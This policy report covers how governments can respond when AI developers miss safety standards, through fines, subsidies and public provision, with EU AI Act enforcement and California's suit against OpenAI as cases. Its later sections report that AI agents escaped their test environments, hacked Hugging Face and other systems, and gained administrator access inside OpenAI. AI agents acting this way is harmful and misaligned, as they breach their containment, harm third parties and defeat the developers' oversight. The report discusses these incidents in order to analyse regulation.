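# What Governments Can Do When AI Developers Fail to Meet Safety Standards: Enforcement, Subsidy and Public Provision

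## Why developers miss safety standards and what a government can do

A mandated safety standard is one that the law requires an AI developer to meet. A voluntary commitment is weaker, since a company can drop it without breaking any law. Mandated standards apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, though each law defines that group differently, by computing power, revenue or spending. The reasons a developer may miss a standard range from profit to honest ignorance. A government can respond by requesting documents, by running its own AI laboratory, or with measures in between.

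A developer under such a standard has four main duties: to publish a risk plan, test its models, guard them against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. The risk plan sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper by 25 researchers, calls such promises "if-then" commitments and recommends that outsiders scrutinise them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper, proposes testing whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help to design a biochemical weapon, and whether it reliably does what its user or developer intends. Security matters because a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's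 safeguards. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already contains several of these duties. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists among them model evaluations, the reduction of systemic risks and reports of serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

### Four reasons for falling short

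The most obvious reason developers miss safety standards is that they gain from doing so. Tests take time, and a rival may release its model first. Bengio and colleagues expected companies to cut corners on safety for a competitive edge, take the rewards and leave society to deal with the consequences. Schuett and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption, among others, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

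Some developers would comply if they could afford to. This may well be true of a new entrant that has to pay for security staff and outside auditors before it has any revenue, but it is a weak excuse for a company that spends billions on computing. Anderljung and colleagues worried about these new entrants.

A third developer has the money and the will to meet the standard but still fails, because nobody knows how to do what it requires. According to Bengio and colleagues, the tests of 2024 could sometimes show that a model had a dangerous ability but could not reliably rule one out, since a model that did not show the ability in a test might show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. If they are right, no developer could strictly have met a law that required proof that a model had no such ability.

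Finally, the developer and the regulator may disagree about what the standard means. Schuett and colleagues distinguish principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, from rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular test protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but are more open to interpretation. Schuett and colleagues still recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. A government that takes this advice should expect good-faith disputes about meaning in the early years.

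The four reasons can look the same to a regulator, which finds that a test report is missing or too thin but does not know why. The company knows, but if it skipped a test to save two months, it has a strong motive to claim that no good test exists. So a regulator usually needs more information before it can choose a remedy.

Governments can respond with enforcement, subsidy or public provision. Enforcement means compelling or punishing a developer through fines, orders to fix a fault, court injunctions, orders to halt a model, or the refusal or withdrawal of a licence. It suits developers that gain from non-compliance. It can also settle a dispute over what a standard means, because every other developer can learn how to read the standard from an authority's order or a court's ruling, although a heavy fine for a first, good-faith misreading would be a crude way to do so. Subsidy means public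 money or tax relief that lowers the cost of safety work, and it suits developers that cannot afford that work. It can also pay for research where no method for meeting the standard exists yet. Bengio and colleagues suggested prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that does not yet exist) alongside ordinary grants. Public provision means that the state does the work itself, whether by testing models in its own laboratory or by building them. It makes most sense where private firms lack the method, or where no firm can be trusted or paid to do the work.

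When nobody has invented the necessary safety test, a fine cannot produce it, but enforcement still has one use: a government can order developers to stop the activity until the test exists. Bengio and colleagues accepted this implication when they wrote that if safety remains too difficult, extreme governance measures would be necessary to keep competition from driving developers to cut corners.

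### When a penalty deters

The economic theory of enforcement goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than their basic motivation.

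Suppose a firm cares only about expected money. Let G be the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance that the regulator catches and punishes the firm, and F the penalty. The firm can expect to make G − p × F by breaking the rule, so it complies if p × F exceeds G.

Suppose a developer can release a model two months early by skipping the required tests, and the head start is worth $50 million. The regulator catches one such breach in ten. A fine of $100 million is twice the gain, but its expected cost is only $10 million, so the developer comes out $40 million ahead on average. The government could make skipping the tests unprofitable on average by raising the fine above $500 million, or by keeping the fine at $100 million and catching more than half of all breaches. A subsidy for testing would instead reduce the developer's gain from skipping the tests.

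Raising the fine looks cheaper than raising the chance of punishment, because inspectors and courts cost money and changing a number in a statute costs almost nothing. Becker found that, if offenders are neutral towards risk, the state minimises its losses by making the chance of punishment (p) tiny and the fine (F) enormous. He did not think that real offenders are neutral towards risk. Estimates from American data on seven felonies suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his model means that they like risk. Those felonies include robbery and burglary, so the estimates are weak evidence about AI companies.

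Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gave a different reason for restraint that applies better to AI developers. He argued that penalties have to rise with the severity of the offence. If a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if a law fined a developer equally for filing its risk plan late and for releasing an untested model, a developer that had already missed the filing date would have no further reason to run the tests. Stigler added that a zealous agency also weakens deterrence by punishing some innocent parties, because obeying the law then protects a firm less.

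The other term, p, depends on what the regulator can find out. Anderljung and colleagues held that every administrative measure depends on adequate information, and they listed powers to demand documents, inspect sites, require audits and oblige companies to report accidents. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers. Repeated offences make detection more likely too. Stigler noted that an offender who faces a chance p of detection each time has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being caught at least once over n offences. If p is one in ten, a developer that skips the tests on seven successive models is slightly more likely than not to be caught at least once, but the models on which it escapes detection will still have reached the public untested.

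### The limit of a firm's assets

All this assumes that the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes parties that are judgment proof, meaning they cannot pay in full what they legally owe. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. A larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that it should not build and then spend too little on safety.

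Suppose a firm spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, r(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm H, the best level of care for society minimises x + r(x) × H. A risk-neutral firm that must pay for any harm it causes, but has assets worth only A, minimises x + r(x) × A instead. When A is smaller than H, the firm takes less care than it should, and Shavell proves that below some level of assets it takes none.

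Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets and a model with a 3 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $20 million safeguard would cut that chance to 2 per cent, reducing the expected harm to society by $1 billion, far more than the safeguard costs. But the developer can lose no more than its $1 billion in assets, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $10 million. Since that is less than the $20 million cost, the developer doesn't adopt the safeguard.

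The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, a firm that took due care owes nothing, even if the accident happens. If the safeguard counts as due care, the same developer can avoid its entire expected loss of $30 million by spending $20 million, so it buys the safeguard. Shavell concludes that the asset problem is less pronounced under negligence for this reason. A penalty for missing a mandated standard works the same way, because a developer that meets the standard pays nothing. This is an argument for setting clear standards rather than relying on damages after a disaster. But the incentive still fails if the developer's assets are too small. With assets of $500 million, the developer would avoid an expected loss of only $15 million, and it would skip the safeguard again.

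Fines, like damages, are limited by what the firm can pay. Pommey (2026) models firms in which the people responsible for safety cannot pay the regulator's monetary penalties, and finds that it then matters which of them the regulator penalises, whereas in the standard theory it does not. In the deterrence condition, F becomes the smaller of the fine and the firm's assets. A start-up worth $200 million that stands to gain $50 million from a breach, with a one in ten chance of punishment, faces an expected penalty of at most $20 million, whatever fine the legislature sets. Only a chance of punishment above one in four would deter it. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in assets can pay most fines, so the limit matters mainly for damages from a catastrophe.

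Firms with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought full cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would not otherwise bear. The state can make insurance compulsory or require a firm to hold a minimum of assets before it starts. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both requirements may shut out some poorer firms that ought to operate. It also finds that insurance strengthens the incentive to take care only where the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, and weakens it elsewhere. With AI safety methods as immature as Bengio and colleagues and Schuett and colleagues describe, it is doubtful that an insurer could tell a careful developer from a careless one. By contrast, the force of a stop order or the loss of a licence does not depend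 on how much money the firm has.

### The enforcement ladder

The firm in Becker's model responds only to prices, and regulators who deal with companies every day tend not to recognise it. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) tried to reconcile the two views. They proposed a set of responses ordered by severity, which they called an enforcement pyramid and this report calls an enforcement ladder. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves up when milder steps fail, and moves down again when the firm corrects its behaviour. It constantly uses the lower rungs but rarely reaches the top.

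They argue for starting with persuasion partly because prosecution takes so much time. A mine inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also leads firms to hunt for loopholes and the state to write ever more specific rules to close them. Regulators have to rely on persuasion anyway in industries where technology changes faster than the rules, as it plainly does in AI.

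The rest of the case concerns motive. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. Some nursing-home managers agreed to costly improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, and said they did so because it was the law or because it was good for the residents. People like this resent a regulator that treats them as crooks, and may stop trying. One administrator complained of an agency whose nurses "always assume the worst". This evidence comes from interviews, and Ayres and Braithwaite concede that people who talked about responsibility quite often didn't act responsibly.

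Persuasion alone fails because some firms exploit it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 per cent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. The figures are one official's impression, but they illustrate how a severe sanction aimed at a few firms also assures the others that they are not foolish to comply.

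Game theory leads to a similar conclusion. John Scholz modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Under his assumptions, the regulator does best with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it at once, and forgiving it as soon as it complies again. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that the more severe the sanctions a regulator can escalate to, the less often it will have to use them. Braithwaite had earlier stressed, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, that the regulator also needs a range of lesser sanctions. An agency that can only close a company is unlikely to do so over a late report, and the company knows that. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economies*, admits that severe sanctions are expensive and require a capable state.

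Tit-for-tat suits AI in one respect, because it requires repeated dealings and a handful of large developers will face the same regulators year after year. But a regulator using it accepts that a firm will get away with cheating once before the regulator retaliates. That is tolerable in a nursing home inspection but much harder to accept if the first breach releases something that nobody can recall. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites, and no later order to Meta could have retrieved those copies.

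### The compliance tools of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues listed compliance tools to address this problem. The group of 24 included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the rules would bind, as well as academics and policy researchers. The mildest tool was voluntary certification, which they thought useful for building habits and institutions but probably insufficient by itself. Next came a supervisory authority that could name offenders publicly, impose fines and, in egregious cases, deny a company access to the market. The most demanding was a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly a second one to develop it, since thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally long before the public sees them. They compared a development licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need to fly in the United States. For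 smaller organisations, they suggested subsidies towards the cost of compliance.

They attached conditions to the stricter tools. Regulators would need workable standards and ways to test against them, which barely existed in 2023, and would have to update both regularly. They would also need enough expert staff to understand the industry without depending on it. The rules should burden developers as little as possible, partly because heavy rules might slow safety research. They proposed licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and thought it could be excessive for the models of the day. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to immediately build the capacity to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared.

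Parts of the list have since become binding law. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information, fine developers and order a model's withdrawal, and American states have passed their own laws with civil penalties for AI developers.

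## The European Union: from information request to fine and withdrawal

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market, which the Act calls providers, have had legal duties since 2 August 2025. For the first twelve months, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could ask providers to cooperate but could not penalise them. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers that *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They range from demanding documents by letter to having a model withdrawn from the European market. By early December 2026 the Commission had used only its power to demand documents.

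Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents, hacking and loss of control among the risks of large-scale harm. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The extra year matters little for a frontier developer that releases new models every few months.

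### The steps of the ladder

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents that the Act already obliges the provider to keep, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for errors. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons.

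Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test the model after consulting the Board, in which the member states sit. It can do so only if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can also demand access to the model through an API (the interface other software uses to reach it) or by other technical means, including access to source code.

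Until August 2026 such access depended on developers' goodwill. In June the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried European officials. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, promised to secure access "if needed" once the new powers began. Agence Europe reported a similar answer from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory.

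*Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties on documentation and copyright (Article 53) or, if the provider is based outside the EU, to appoint a representative there (Article 54). The Commission can ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

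Article 55 sets out the duties to test models and reduce systemic risk, but Article 93 does not mention it. On a plain reading, the Commission therefore has to evaluate a model before it can tell the provider how to make it safer. It can fine a provider that skipped a safety test without evaluating the model. Article 93 also does not expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal, which, like any other measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate".

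Before any of these steps, the AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the provider explains its tests and safeguards. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during talks about corrective measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer to change their behaviour and the Commission ends its investigation without finding an infringement. Commitments can come much faster than a contested decision, but they don't settle what the standard means, so other developers learn less from them than from a ruling.

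Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaches the Act's duties, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access, or fails to carry out a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for offences over information and access, but the official text sets a single ceiling for all offences. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and whether the fine is proportionate.

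To impose a fine, the Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This is easy to show when a developer skipped a test to save time, but a developer that failed because nobody has invented an adequate test can argue that it was not negligent, and it may well be right. Article 93 does not require fault, so the Commission could still ask that developer to restrict or withdraw its model.

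The Commission decides on fines and informs the Board afterwards. Christoph considers this an advantage over EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities share enforcement and some have been slow and understaffed. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. A separate Commission regulation governs evaluations and fine proceedings. It has applied since 10 August 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, provides for written observations, access to the Commission's file, protection of confidential information and limitation periods. The draft also required any decision demanding access to a model to specify the technical means, components and conditions, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Court of Justice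 of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, according to *Recital 169* (an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The Commission's strongest measure, withdrawal of a model, is weaker than it looks. The Act lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, and the penalty in Article 101 for ignoring the request is a fine. A provider that kept its model on the market would face another proceeding and another fine under the same ceiling. A stop order that a court can enforce by means other than fines does not have this weakness. A large company with offices and customers in Europe would probably comply, but the Commission has not yet tested this.

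### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in the week of 24 August 2026, when it sent information requests to AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and he is well placed to know because his firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had both reported the requests by 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which AFP quoted in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

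The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, but did not name them. Most of the letters seem to have concerned copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mätzler said that only providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Virkkunen confirmed that these included some developers of the most advanced models, and said that others received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

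The safety questions covered three of the duties that outsiders know least about. The Commission asked how companies use physical security and cybersecurity to stop people or AIs from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Because these questions are about methods, the answers should help the AI Office distinguish companies that are unwilling to comply from those that do not know how.

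The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether a provider could ignore them. According to the note on Mondaq, the doubt probably comes from the Act's rules for certain AI systems, meaning products built on a model. Those rules distinguish a simple request, which the company need not answer, from a request by formal decision, which it must. Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction, so a provider of a general-purpose model has to answer either way. Euractiv describes a gentler practice, in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that as well. Giving incorrect or misleading answers is a separate offence, so a company could take a greater risk by replying carelessly than by replying late.

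### What had followed by December 2026

The AI Office sent the requests weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and hacked outside organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It wrote to both companies about the incidents because it found the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules".

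It isn't clear how many letters the Office sent about the incidents. In Dublin Virkkunen described questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects of the August requests. On 9 November she told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first requests and that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents "last Friday" (6 November), according to the Portuguese news site ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* date the questions about the incidents to October, so there may have been two rounds.

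The content of the requests is better established. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By then, there was no public record of a fine, a corrective measure or an evaluation under Article 92 against any provider.

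Formal proceedings would have to address whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Lawyers dispute this, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. As Punto Informatico reports in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, they argue that the Act applies to models on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggested another way around the Act's research exemption, which is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

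Neither reading is absurd, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. Good-faith disputes like this one are likely under the broad principles that Schuett and colleagues prefer. A formal decision with a small fine or none could be enough to bring the dispute before the Court.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains much of the detail that the Act leaves open. The Code is voluntary and has three chapters, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

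A company that does not sign the Code, such as Meta, must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. According to Christoph's summary of the Commission's guidelines, signatories enjoy increased trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. Signing can also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when setting the amount.

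Signing the Code has not protected companies from scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies the Commission publicly confirmed it was questioning, are both signatories. Signing may even make a case against a company easier to prove, since the company has put in writing what it considers adequate. This risk could discourage companies from signing if the extra trust that comes with it turns out to be worth little in practice.

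### Whether the fine is large enough

As the previous section explained, a fine deters a violation only if the chance of punishment times the fine exceeds the gain. Article 101 caps the fine at 3 per cent of turnover, so a provider with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined at most €1.2 billion. If it expects to gain €1 billion by releasing a model before finishing the required tests, the chance of punishment must exceed 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 per cent, to deter it. If the chance is only one in ten, the maximum fine deters only violations that would gain the provider less than €120 million.

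Even this calculation overstates the Act's deterrent effect, because it assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine and the Court upholds it. If the provider expects a fine of half the ceiling, or €600 million, it would still gain €400 million even if the Commission were certain to fine it.

The maximum fine depends on the whole company's turnover, so it affects competing companies unequally. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. With a fine of that size, a chance of punishment of about 11 per cent would be enough to make the same €1 billion gain unattractive. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is the fixed sum of €15 million, which is more than 3 per cent of its turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could lose 30 per cent of it. Relative to size, the maximum is therefore harshest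 for newcomers, which may be least able to afford compliance. By comparison, the EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover, and its data protection law up to 4 per cent.

Withdrawal can make up part of the shortfall by taking away some of the provider's gain. Suppose the Commission also gets the €40 billion provider to withdraw its model early enough to remove half of the €1 billion gain. Punishment now costs the provider €1.7 billion in total, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it falls from 83 to about 59 per cent. But the withdrawal has to come quickly, because a withdrawal after two years of proceedings takes away almost none of the advantage of a two-month head start.

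The chance of punishment depends on what the Commission can find out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Virkkunen said in November that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but admitted to ECO that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report is also little help when a company has not noticed an incident, and Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

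The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a provider's model and suspect a breach. The office has little capacity. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Christoph thinks the shortage of independent experts who can evaluate a frontier model is even worse. With so few people, it is hard to believe that any single breach has an 83 per cent chance of leading to the maximum fine.

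### Early penalties or more dialogue

Fines may still deter more than this arithmetic suggests, because other companies see them. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) compared how often US pulp and paper mills broke legal limits on waste water discharges after a state regulator had fined them and after it had fined another mill in the same state. One additional fine reduced the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, for example from 6 per cent of discharges to about 2 per cent. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation among mills in the state, rather than from the fined mill's own response. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

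This casts some doubt on relying on talks, and on Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to start with persuasion. It is less certain how far the finding applies to AI. The mills knew how to meet their numerical limits, and regular measurements showed when they had exceeded them. An AI developer has broader duties, and a breach can stay hidden for months. The study is also observational, and states choose when to fine. Still, it identifies a mechanism, that firms revise their view of the regulator after seeing it punish another firm, which should work at least as well among a handful of AI companies that follow each other closely.

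Researchers and civil-society groups made a similar argument in a letter to the Commission before the powers took effect. They asked it to use its tools "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus its few staff on the developers of the most capable models and to act before a major incident. Wilson Sonsini notes that the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency have also called for strong enforcement.

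*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which Commission experts discuss a provider's tests and safeguards with the company, as the Commission's first tool of choice. The Commission expected these dialogues to intensify after August, and it holds its formal powers in reserve for cases where they are not enough. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because the methods for testing models are immature, no court has interpreted the Act's safety duties, and a small office would damage its reputation by losing its first big case. Companies may also disclose more to a regulator that isn't yet looking for grounds to fine them.

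The EU's experience with the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, suggests a middle course. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph believes the proceedings alone made platforms take the law more seriously, though he gives no figures. The Commission's first moves under the AI Act look similar. It sent more than 30 requests within a month instead of waiting for one company to fail badly. This is the more active of the two approaches Christoph had outlined in May.

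American trade policy is another reason for caution. When the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading AI developers are American, and Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could escalate tensions with the US. A €1.2 billion fine could provoke tariffs that cost Europe more than the fine itself, and a company that expects its government to retaliate may well take the threat of a fine less seriously. There is no direct evidence that Trump's threats have slowed enforcement of the AI Act, and the Google case shows that the Commission will sometimes fine an American company anyway. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic by January 2027, it will have acted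 within the six months that Touzet considered decisive.

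## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the penalties in state law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The European Commission was still collecting answers about the AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests. California has had a law on frontier developers, SB 53, since January 2026, but Bonta brought both of his claims under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The fine for each violation is small, but a judge can also order a company to change how it works.

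### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a long task without step-by-step instructions. State attorneys general described the test in their 4 August letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from carrying out dangerous hacking.

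Switching such filters off makes sense because a test with them on would measure the filters as well as the model, and the developer would learn little about what a thief could do with the weights. But safety then depends on the isolation of the test environment and on staff noticing when that isolation fails.

The agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents took part. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

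More cases came to light over the following months. The state alleges that OpenAI's models had already obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that a swarm of agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI itself. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI eventually told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK rightly cautions that they are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

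### From letter to lawsuit

The states escalated in steps, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, but quickly. In their letter of 4 August, the attorneys general warned OpenAI that they intended to take "decisive action to protect our citizens". On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the end of that month. California sued about seven weeks later, 15 weeks after the first letter.

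The two sides disagree about what happened in those seven weeks. When the subpoena arrived, OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" the investigation. It says the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did disclose that there were more than 80 incidents, so it cannot have refused everything, but that number is of little use to a regulator trying to learn why each one happened.

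A lawsuit can help with this problem even before any ruling. Once a civil case is under way, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge settles disputes about what the company must produce. Bonta's office has also asked members of the public with relevant information to come forward.

### What the state has to prove

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state needs to prove only one of the three.

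A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. Laws against hacking usually punish people who knowingly break in, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents' actions. A court would therefore have to decide, with little precedent, whether a company can be responsible for a break-in that its software carried out and its staff did not order.

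To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. The state says that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. This looks like the easier route, because the state can compare the company's public statements with its records. It still has to show that the statements were specific enough to mislead, which a general promise to take safety seriously probably would not be.

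Courts often decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. In its second claim, public nuisance, the state similarly argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. Under California law, a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable.

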